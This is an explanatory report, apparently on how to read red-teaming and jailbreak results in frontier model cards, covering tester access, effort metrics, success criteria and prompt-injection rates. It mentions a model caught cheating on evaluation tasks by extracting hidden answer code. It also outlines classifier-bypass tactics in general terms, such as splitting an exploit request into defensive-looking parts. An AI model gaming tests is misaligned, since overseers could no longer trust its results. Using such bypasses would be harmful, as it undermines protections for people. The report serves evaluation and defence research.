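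OpenAI's fixes before launch may explain part of this difference. AISI's experts could also adapt to what they saw of the safeguards, while FAR.AI's headline estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and says a clean result on its leaderboard doesn't certify a model as secure.

### Do the instructions decide what testers find?

Testers need to be told what to look for before they start attacking a model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much the wording of these instructions matters. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some instructions never explained what would count as harmful.

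They then ran an experiment with AI attackers, starting from five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, AISI and the South Korean university KAIST had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy separately, each at three levels of precision, producing 45 sets. The least precise versions named only the general harm, and the most precise also named a specific example.

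The same attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five open-weight models. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the answers out of ten, and six or more counted as a successful attack. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 results.

| What differed in the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Precision of the named harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
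| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, though most were small. More precise instructions succeeded less often for physical harm and autonomy, but the most precise version succeeded most often for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the general instruction to 5.3% with the most specific one, probably because naming a severe harm triggered refusals. The main patterns appeared again when an unnamed frontier model was the attacker, and when it was the target.

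The evidence is weaker for examples, definitions and length than for precision. The researchers assigned the level of precision, but the other features came with the original instructions. There were only five original sets of instructions, so the sets with examples may have done better for some other reason.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision". This is partly true by logic alone, since an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody looked for. But the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm a red team discovers. Their strongest quantitative evidence is that a typical change in the harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%.

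Some of the effect of changing the harm must also come from the targets. If a model resists requests about physical harm better than requests about psychological harm, the testers have found a real property of the model, and the instructions only determined which harm they tested. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in results, and adding the harm, the original instructions and the target raised this to about 10%. Low figures are common for yes-or-no outcomes, but these don't support the word "largely".

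AISI's thirtyfold gap is better evidence that the choice of harms matters. The two sets of results suggest that readers should first find out which harms the testers had to look for, and then consider the exact wording of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them when the text itself could be misused, which would help readers with both. OpenAI says its outside testers for GPT-5.6 focused on universal jailbreaks and had grading rules for cyber and biological risks. This is useful, but OpenAI doesn't publish those rules.

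### Prompt injection is a separate claim

Prompt injection usually targets the user, as in the toaster example, so readers have to judge resistance to it separately from resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped very few high-risk biology jailbreaks without its classifiers, but resisted every attack in OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in connected apps.

"Prompt injection" covers several tests of very different difficulty. In the July card, Sol scored 100% on that connected-apps test but 91.0% on stronger attacks through search and function calls. OpenAI replaced both tests in the Astra card with attacks from GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system, because recent models were scoring near the maximum. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, apparently for Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. Astra also resisted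 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions.

However, OpenAI had trained Astra against attacks from the same system, GPT-Red. In the fixed jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes the result more informative about new attacks. OpenAI mentions no such precaution for the prompt-injection test, so Astra may be excellent at resisting GPT-Red but somewhat less good at resisting attackers who work differently.

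The Gray Swan test is useful here because its attacks came from outside OpenAI. It used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's prompt-injection competitions, in which attackers hid text meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments while it was writing code, using tools or operating a computer. With safeguards on, Astra had an estimated 8.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attack attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

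Astra's 8.5% failure rate covers repeated attempts, while its 0.21% rate is an average per attempt. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Repetition therefore accounts for some of the gap, and the different attacks and settings could account for the rest. Real attempts also aren't independent, since one weak scenario may fail repeatedly while others never do. The figure for repeated attempts is probably more useful for deciding whether to let an agent read email from strangers, because an attacker can send more than one email.

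### The case for a narrow scope

Testers have limited time, and the worst harms are much worse than the rest. Helping someone spread a dangerous virus could contribute to many deaths, while writing a gory story mostly breaks a content rule. If a month of expert work can make biological misuse much harder, spending that month on gore instead would be a poor choice. AISI's results suggest that concentrated effort works, as the second system in its comparison took about 40 times longer to break on biology than the first. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

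Developers can also estimate how often milder harms would occur. OpenAI did this by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with Sol writing the final answer. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns would break the harassment policy, and that the rate of disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. For problems that come up in ordinary use, such an estimate is more informative than a test against determined attackers.

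The drawback is that less protected harms can get worse with little attention. Sol scored 0.708 on OpenAI's gore benchmark, down from 0.800 for GPT-5.5, and the cheaper Terra and Luna scored 0.600 and 0.585. OpenAI acknowledges the drop, but someone who read only about the jailbreak campaign would not learn of it. Severity can also be hard to judge in advance. Google DeepMind and xAI treat harmful manipulation as a severe risk, but OpenAI leaves it out of its main categories.

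A developer can reasonably focus on a few harms if it names them and doesn't call the whole model "robust to jailbreaks" based on the result. Testing only a few routes of attack for those harms is harder to defend. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use a photograph, write in another language or open a second account, and has an incentive to pick a route the red team didn't try.

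## Checking who tested, with what access and for how long

Outside testers who attacked GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the safety monitor meant to block them. Ordinary users see only an answer, a refusal or an error. If an expert with that extra access breaks the system in an afternoon, an attacker without it might need much longer. If the expert fails, the safeguards have passed a harder test than most attackers could set. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know what the testers could see and how much work they put in.

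### Five levels of access

Developers can give testers anything from an ordinary account to the model's weights. One team may have several kinds of access at once.

| Access | Failures it can reveal | How the tester's position differs from an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Failures that customers could meet, including flaws in the software around the model | Very little, unless the developer exempts the tester from bans |
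| Test interface that copies the product | Failures that appear only after many attempts, found before release | Testers can send attacks in bulk, and the copy may not match the product |
| Grey-box access | Weak points in particular safeguards | Testers see which layer blocked them, and sometimes why |
| Model with refusals removed | Gaps in the classifiers and monitors | An attacker would have to defeat the refusals as well |
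| Weights | Weaknesses that testers can find only by examining or retraining the model | Outsiders shouldn't have the weights of a closed model, but anyone can download an open one |

Testers can find serious problems with little more than the public product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A test of the model alone would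 have missed this, because part of the weakness was in ordinary software.

The main risk of a test interface is that the copy differs from the real thing, as AISI found with GPT-5.5.

Grey-box access helps testers choose what to try next by showing them which part of the system stopped an attempt. Suppose the no-spoilers model from earlier has a classifier that blocks any answer naming the murderer. A customer whose trick fails sees only an apology and can't tell whether the model or the classifier stopped it. A grey-box tester can see that the model wrote the name and the classifier blocked it. The tester can then keep the same trick and try to get past the classifier, perhaps by asking for the murderer's job instead. If the tester can also read the classifier's policy, and it mentions only names, they don't have to guess what it will miss.

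Removing the model's refusals lets testers examine the outer layers separately. Any block must then come from a classifier or monitor, and testers can try hundreds of requests without inventing a disguise for each. However, an attack that works in this setup may fail on the full system. The disguise needed to get past the real model's refusals could make the classifier more or less likely to flag the conversation.

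Testers' access to the weights matters most for open models, because real attackers have it too. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. For a closed model, testing with the weights shows what could happen if someone stole them. It can also produce attacks that work through the normal interface, so it may be useful even if the weights stay secret.

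### What OpenAI let its testers see

The four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 got access on June 3, 2026, 36 days before the general release. OpenAI's test interface showed them the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the text it generates before blocking or allowing a response. They also saw the classifiers' labels in real time. AISI could see both, plus the exact wording of the policies.

OpenAI calls the access it gave testers "unprecedented". That may be true for the private firms, but AISI had already read the monitor's reasoning in 2025, when it tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI also had prototypes of the safeguards then, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI switched off account bans and disabled certain protections so that AISI could test parts of the system separately.

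The table below compares the access OpenAI describes for four rounds of outside safeguard testing. "Not mentioned" means only that OpenAI doesn't list that kind of access, so testers may still have had it.

| | AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Private firms on GPT-5.6 | AISI on GPT-5.6 | Private firms on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
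| Feedback from safeguards | Not mentioned | Live classifier labels | Live classifier labels | Blocking decisions at different stages |
| Policy text | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Not mentioned | Exact wording | Not mentioned |
| Model with guardrails removed | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Account bans switched off | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
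| Dates | From May 2025 through GPT-5's release in August | From June 3, 2026, for more than a month | Several rounds, no dates | No dates |

The access described for the private firms that tested Astra is more limited. OpenAI calls it "controlled grey-box access" and says it included feedback on blocking decisions, but doesn't mention the monitor's reasoning or the policy text. Many of OpenAI's own red teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal policies behind its safeguards. The firms may have seen more than the card lists, but "grey-box" can evidently mean anything from learning which layer blocked a request to reading the monitor's reasoning about it.

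The Astra card also leaves out how long the firms worked. Its account of the jailbreak testing covers SecureBio and the four firms but includes no safeguard test by AISI, a significant absence given AISI's success against GPT-5.6.

### How privileged access changes the meaning of a result

Privileged access makes weaknesses easier to find, so the speed at which testers with access succeed overstates how easily an outsider could do the same. Their failures are more reassuring than those of testers without it, because testers with access could see each near miss and build on it.

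OpenAI says of its 2025 work with AISI that real attackers wouldn't have the monitor's reasoning, details of the safeguards' design or immunity from bans, and that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. This is fair, but OpenAI doesn't say how much harder. If privileged access made the search ten times faster, a jailbreak that took AISI eight hours would take an equally skilled outsider 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. A criminal group could spend that long on it. If the attack depended on a detail that outsiders couldn't infer, they might never find it.

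To measure the effect of privileged access, a developer could have similar teams attack the same system with and without it. OpenAI reports no such experiment for GPT-5.6 or Astra. Comparing FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol with AISI's doesn't isolate the effect, because the two tests differed in more than access.

Finding a jailbreak can require more access than using one. A tester may need to see the monitor's reasoning to discover which disguise works, but anyone who later learns of the disguise can type it into the public product. Outsiders may be less likely to find an attack that testers needed privileged access to discover, but that is no reason to think the attack would do less damage once they had it.

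Account bans complicate this further. OpenAI says that by the end of the 2025 work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get a universal attack past the whole system, and that its attempts triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably lose the account before finishing, so a test with bans switched off leaves out a real protection. But attackers can open more accounts, or develop much of an attack on another model and bring it over when it is nearly ready. The value of bans depends on how well the developer connects such activity, which a test of individual jailbreaks doesn't measure.

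A clean result deserves extra weight only for access the testers actually had. Astra's clean result came from experienced firms that could see where their attacks failed, so it is better evidence than four firms typing into ChatGPT would have produced. It might have been stronger if the firms had also read the monitor's reasoning, as the GPT-5.6 firms did.

Even full access to the safeguards' internals can't entirely make up for the advantages that attackers have over testers. After a release, many people can try attacks for as long as the model stays available, and they can copy what works for others.

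### Hours, weeks and computing time

OpenAI says it spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards in 2025, across three campaigns. If these were hours of human work, they equal about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The announcement doesn't give the number of testers, which matters a good deal. A hundred people working 50 hours each would bring a wider range of ideas than five people working 1,000 hours each, but many would still be learning the system when they stopped. The smaller group would know the system thoroughly but might all get stuck in the same places.

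AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 is the time experts took to succeed, while the 5,000 hours are the total time testers worked, whatever they found. The two figures don't show that the 2025 safeguards were 800 times harder to break, because testers in those campaigns may have found many failures along the way. A total is most informative when testers found nothing.

Neither figure includes what testers knew beforehand. OpenAI says that its regular red teamers build up techniques over many launches, so six hours of work may draw on years of practice.

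Calendar time doesn't show how much work testers did. The private firms' month or more with GPT-5.6 could have meant dozens of people working full time or a few people fitting it around other clients. Some of that testing may also have taken place after people began using the models, since OpenAI said in an earlier card for a preview of GPT-5.6 that testing would continue "during the preview period". When a developer claims testing "before release", it helps to check which release it means.

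Some developers also count hours from bug bounties, in which they invite outsiders to attack a system and pay for qualifying findings. Participants decide whether to join and when to stop, so the organiser may have to estimate the total hours or rely on what participants report. A thousand bounty hours could include many short visits from people repeating an attack they saw online, or work by a talented attacker whom the developer would never have thought to hire. Readers can't tell which from the number of hours.

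Automated red teaming is measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips that run AI models. OpenAI converts work on different chips into the equivalent time on an Nvidia A100. By that measure, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, or about what 1,000 A100s could do in a month. The search combined three methods: improving attacks step by step towards a higher score, training attackers through reinforcement learning (which rewards success), and giving attackers extra computing time to try alternatives.

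The corresponding figure for Astra is 200,000, less than a third of the GPT-5.6 figure. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how hard OpenAI searched. The Astra figure covers one measured portion of the automated testing and includes only the computing that Astra itself used to respond, not the computing used by models that wrote the attacks or helped in other ways. OpenAI presents the GPT-5.6 figure as a total for its search methods and doesn't say whether it made the same exclusions.

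The exclusions could be large. If Astra's responses accounted for a quarter of the computing in the measured portion, that portion alone would have taken 800,000 GPU-hours, compared with close to 200,000 if they accounted for nearly all of it. OpenAI gives no breakdown, so readers can't tell which figure is closer.

Even if OpenAI had counted both the same way, more GPU-hours wouldn't necessarily mean a better search. If a model needs more computing for each response, the same GPU-hours allow fewer attacks. A better attacker gets more from each attempt, and OpenAI says that newer attackers such as GPT-Red use computing more efficiently. The Astra searches also used the model's chain of thought and the internal policies. So Astra's search could have been weaker or much stronger than GPT-5.6's.

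OpenAI gave the 700,000 figure in the preview card and repeated it in the card for the general release. The search may have mostly finished by the preview, or OpenAI may not have updated the number. Either way, readers can't tell from the figure how much automated testing the final safeguards received after the last changes.

Computing time doesn't substitute for expert time either. AISI's experts often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had searched the same model extensively. Readers could judge effort better from the number of testers, the hours each worked, and the number of attacks they tried on the final version.

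### Who picks the testers and who publishes the results

OpenAI chose firms it already knew for both GPT-5.6 and Astra. It argues that long relationships let testers learn its policies and safeguards. This is plausible, since a team that spends its first week learning the rules has less time to attack. But OpenAI has also had time to learn the firms' methods. It tests new models against old jailbreaks, so a firm that relies on variations of its earlier attacks may find them already blocked. A new team might find something the familiar firms would miss, even if it did worse on average.

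A firm that wants another contract has a reason to find impressive jailbreaks, but it may also hesitate to argue when the client rates one as minor. Payment terms could strengthen either incentive, since a bonus for each finding rewards a different kind of work from a flat fee. In its accounts of the private firms' jailbreak testing, OpenAI doesn't name the firms, explain how it paid them, or say whether they can publish their results.

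These omissions are common. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, written by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to early 2025. It scored each report zero, one or two for how fully it disclosed various details.

| Detail | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Evaluators' access and resources, including time | 7 |
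| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| How evaluators were selected, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| Conditions under which the results would become out of date | 0 |

The seven reports that covered access and resources all scored one, meaning they gave minimal information. The three in the fourth row look even weaker, because they mostly described contracts with people hired to provide a human baseline (a score to compare the model with) and said little about the evaluators themselves.

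Staufer and colleagues scored disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that the testing was bad. Their sample was small and predates the 2026 cards, and it covered evaluations in general, including many that weren't red teaming. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes access in more detail than most of what they found, but it doesn't mention pay or contracts, which fits the older pattern.

Developers face little formal pressure to say more. Of 21 governance frameworks in the same study, only two called for reports to disclose evaluators' access and resources, and none of the six company policies did. Eight of the 21 called for disclosure of matters such as selection and compensation. The eight included the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not those of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

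The study also includes interviews with ten experts, some of whom pointed out that outside testers need developers' permission to access private models. OpenAI likewise describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary. Testers who depend on permission have some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it never threatens to withdraw access. Other experts described a conflict between the time evaluators want and the commercial pressure to release quickly.

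METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has been unusually open about its terms. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its summary before publication (METR, 2026). This requirement came with the sensitive information that OpenAI shared. METR tested the model's capabilities, not its safeguards, and had generous access, including the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought.

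METR had accepted the same condition for its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, and noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR and OpenAI informally understood that reviewers would look for confidential material and would not interfere with METR's conclusions about risk. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

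In the GPT-5.6 summary, which OpenAI approved, METR reported that it had caught Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't use its review to remove embarrassing findings, though an outsider can't tell what a tester decided to leave out.

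AISI published its own evaluation of GPT-5.5, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's account. OpenAI's summary of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 is more credible because it includes AISI's unwelcome prediction that more testing would find similar jailbreaks. For the private firms' jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 and Astra, the cards contain only OpenAI's account of what the firms did and found.

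## Checking what counted as a successful attack

Anthropic hired a company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Fable 5.1. The company's testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for publicly documented software flaws. They reported 11 "candidate breaks", and Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts. One break consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and had never shown the model the target or the overall goal. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

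The same 74 hours therefore contain 11 successes, four or none, depending on the success criterion. In its summary, Anthropic says the testers got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. That is accurate, but a reader worried about attackers combining several models might count the four. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results unaided, which would make the four unimportant, but it doesn't report testing this.

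Gray Swan also used its automated attacker to test Fable 5.1 on 24 pieces of code, each with a known flaw. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. None of these answers counted against the model, because Anthropic now lets all users look for flaws in source code. Fable 5 blocked more of this work, so the same answers might have counted as a bypass in June.

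Not every trick that beats a classifier produces something harmful. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests it would prefer to allow, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets the model to answer a request inside that margin has beaten the classifier but hasn't obtained the dangerous help it is meant to block.

### Definitions of a universal jailbreak

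OpenAI and Anthropic both worry most about universal jailbreaks, but they test for them differently. OpenAI told the private firms attacking GPT-5.6 to look for methods that produced prohibited output on "multiple examples", then tried the candidate jailbreaks on long hacking tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first measured "coverage gain", apparently meaning how much more prohibited help an attack unlocks, and then how much the attack reduces the model's ability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets a broader test, describing a "highly effective" universal jailbreak as one that extracts detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain.

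| Where the definition applies | How many requests must the method unlock? | How good must the answers be? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, private firms | More than one | Bad enough to fail a grading rubric, then useful on long hacking tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, private firms | Enough to show a gain, with no published cutoff | Close enough to the model's normal ability, with no published cutoff |
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, 2025 | Most of the questions in a domain | Detailed, accurate and comprehensive |

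These rules can give different results, as the no-spoilers model from earlier shows. Suppose it has to protect the endings of 20 novels. One trick gets it to name the murderer in six of them, always correctly. Another gets it to name a murderer in 15, but usually the wrong one. The first trick passes OpenAI's initial test for GPT-5.6, and the second may pass too, if the rubric penalizes any attempt to answer. Neither meets Anthropic's 2025 description, because the first works on too few novels and the second is wrong too often. Under the Astra rules, both show some gain, but the second would do badly when OpenAI checked how much of the model's ability was left.

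Anthropic acknowledges that both properties are matters of degree. A developer still has to set a threshold before it can report that testers found nothing, and attacks just below that threshold can be real. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added mitigations. Someone who read only that the four private firms found nothing could wrongly conclude that nobody had jailbroken Astra before release.

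OpenAI says that previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no "qualifying exploit outcomes" against Astra on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic, which uses the same benchmark, says it awards up to 16 flags, from simple steps such as triggering a crash to full control over what code runs. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 averaged about 12 flags but completed a full exploit in 54% of runs (222 of 410). OpenAI doesn't say how many flags a jailbroken Astra would have needed for its result to qualify.

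### What 83%, 10% and 0% measure for GPT-5.6

The CyberGym benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Its scores for OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol each measure something different.

| Test | Tasks solved | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.6% | Sol's ordinary ability |
| Attack, with blocking off | 83.0% | The ability that remains under the attack |
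| Attack, against the first safeguards | 10.0% | How often the attacker could finish a task despite the safeguards |
| Same attack, after further mitigations | 0% | Whether the new safeguards stop this attack |

The first two scores matter because some jailbreaks make a model worse at its work, for example by disguising a request so elaborately that the model fails to follow it. This attack lowered Sol's score by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An attacker who got past the safeguards would have had almost all of the model's capability.

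The first safeguards cut the score from 83.0% to 10.0%, so they stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But OpenAI counted a success only when the attacker solved a whole task, which meant getting past every safeguard across hundreds of interactions with tools. If a task takes 200 interactions, a single block ends it, and each interaction has a 99% chance of getting through, the attacker would finish only about 13% of tasks without a block. Sol can't solve some tasks even without safeguards, so the score would be about 11%. A score near 10% is therefore compatible with safeguards that block only 1% of individual interactions.

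Counting whole tasks suits the long hacking operations that OpenAI worries about most. But the CyberGym score doesn't measure how often the attack gets a single prohibited response, which matters for harms that need only one good answer.

The 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had studied before it strengthened the system and ran the attack again. It isn't an estimate of how often the next attacker would succeed.

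Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its cards because recent models score near the top. An easy benchmark can still show whether safeguards block an attack, but it is poor at detecting a small loss of ability, since a slightly impaired model may still solve easy tasks. OpenAI's use of ExploitBench to grade jailbreaks of Astra should help detect such losses.

Anthropic has published a similar figure for one known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That describes a strong defence against a single technique, but an attacker who can keep trying could still get through.

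### Who grades, which requests and how many tries

Both companies report either attack success rates or the share of attacks that the system resisted. These rates are simple to calculate, but people could disagree about them, mainly because of three choices that testers make first.

A program can sometimes check directly whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic has an automated attacker that can query a model up to 400 times per attempt, see when the safeguards block it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. It works in a sealed test environment, where a separate check confirms whether it achieved its goal. This check keeps confident but useless answers from counting as successes, but it also gives no credit for partial help that a human attacker could have used to finish the attack.

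Most harmful answers have no such check, so testers use people or language models as judges. In *BioTIER*, the test SecureBio ran on Astra, a panel of models counts an unblocked answer as a refusal if it judges that the answer has no real substance. According to OpenAI, SecureBio had earlier found that answers that weren't refusals varied considerably in risk. Two systems with the same refusal rate could therefore differ in how dangerous their remaining answers are.

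*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. If each judge wrongly labeled 10% of harmless answers as harmful, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would mislabel only 2.8%. Judges built in similar ways probably share some mistakes, so the real reduction in false alarms is likely to be smaller. Because the judges rechecked only apparent successes, they couldn't add harmful answers that the first check missed.

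Testing a new model only on attacks that beat an old one will make the new model look more robust than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 attacks that beat the first model, the first will resist none of them and the second will resist about 90%.

OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This probably overstates the improvement, because the prompts came from attackers aimed at earlier models. Keeping one attacker out of Astra's training doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

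Other tests suggest much of the improvement is real. On SecureBio's requests, which OpenAI didn't choose, the refusal rate rose from 66.2% for Sol to 82.9% for Astra. Some of that rise may reflect more refusals of all kinds, since the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

An attack is more likely to work at least once if it is tried more times. If each try is independent and works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

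| Success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In its conversations with adaptive attackers, OpenAI gives the attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. But more attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model would still fail 63% of tests with 100 attempts. OpenAI warns in the July card that scores from tests with many attempts depend on the robustness of the grader as well as the model.

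The 63% figure depends on the tries being independent, and often they aren't. An average success rate of 1% across 100 requests could mean that each request has a 1% chance of working. After 100 tries at each, an attacker would expect to succeed on about 63 of them. But the same average could also mean that one request always works and the other 99 never do, in which case the attacker would succeed on only that one, however many times they tried.

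*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, shows how a single-try average can hide this difference. The researchers repeatedly sampled a model's answers to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The average success rate on one try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures. The success rates of individual prompts changed much more, and many moved away from always or never succeeding towards succeeding some of the time. Repeated tries help an attacker most with prompts that succeed only some of the time.

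### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on invalid comparisons of success rates. In their hypothetical example, a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. The new one did better in that test, but calling it the better jailbreak needs more support, because that claim also covers attacks and requests beyond the test.

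In the paper's analogy, 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 40% on the old drug survive for three. Comparing these rates is useless, however many patients took part, because they measure different things. Few medical researchers would make this mistake, but according to the paper, its equivalent is common in red teaming. For example, one study may count an attack as successful if any of 50 tries works, while another allows only one try.

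The paper sets out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the quantities behind the two rates must be comparable. Each depends on what counts as harmful, which requests attackers are assumed to make, and what resources and information they have.
- **Measurement validity:** the test must measure those quantities accurately. A judge that mistakes a polite refusal for compliance would fail this condition, even if the definition of success were perfect.

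A precise definition isn't enough. The researchers imagine a test that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Judges could apply this test without error, but it would not measure safety.

By these standards, OpenAI's drop from 10.0% to 0% on CyberGym is a good comparison, since the safeguards changed while the attack, the kind of task and the rule for success apparently stayed the same. The private firms' results for GPT-5.6 and Astra are much harder to compare. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all the firms' findings on GPT-5.6 before launch, and that the firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack that drew out several prohibited answers but badly impaired the model could have counted as a finding in July and fallen short of the new criteria in September. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks that fell short, so readers can't tell how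 much of the change from some findings to none came from the new criteria.

Red teaming can still be useful when these conditions fail. One reproducible jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing any success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues object to the comparisons, but note that red teaming traditionally served to find and describe weaknesses.

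### Anthropic's 2025 public challenge

In 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its classifiers, which blocked questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get answers to eight questions. A grader compared each answer with a list of expected details and gave feedback on the score.

Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them, or 1.2%, answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and their average was 50 hours. The 339 exclude people who failed the first question, so less than 1.2% of all participants answered all eight.

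Four people passed, but at most four found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on every question. Someone could also pass by building a new attack for each question. The questions evidently took separate work. Even after answering seven, participants needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

The result also depended on the pass marks. Anthropic compared the average passing answer with answers from a version of the model without safeguards. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers scored 59% to 75% as high as that model's answers. On the eighth, they scored slightly higher, at 4.8 points against 4.4. If Anthropic had required participants to match the model without safeguards on every question, perhaps nobody would have passed. But participants usually moved on once they reached the pass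 mark, so the scores don't show the best they could have done.

In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on another version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that produced answers to most questions roughly as detailed as the unguarded model's. Comparing this result with the public challenge doesn't show that the public did better than the invited testers, because the challenge had lower pass marks for most questions, different participants and a different version of the classifiers.

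Neither result applies directly to the product Anthropic later released. Anthropic used smaller classifiers in production and wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that both changes could make the classifiers easier to bypass.

The definition of success also affects what testers look for. Anthropic's bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and paid more for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. A tester who found a method that unlocked only one dangerous answer had little financial reason to develop it. Anthropic judged such narrow threats less likely than sustained misuse, but acknowledged that its protection against them was weaker.

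### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

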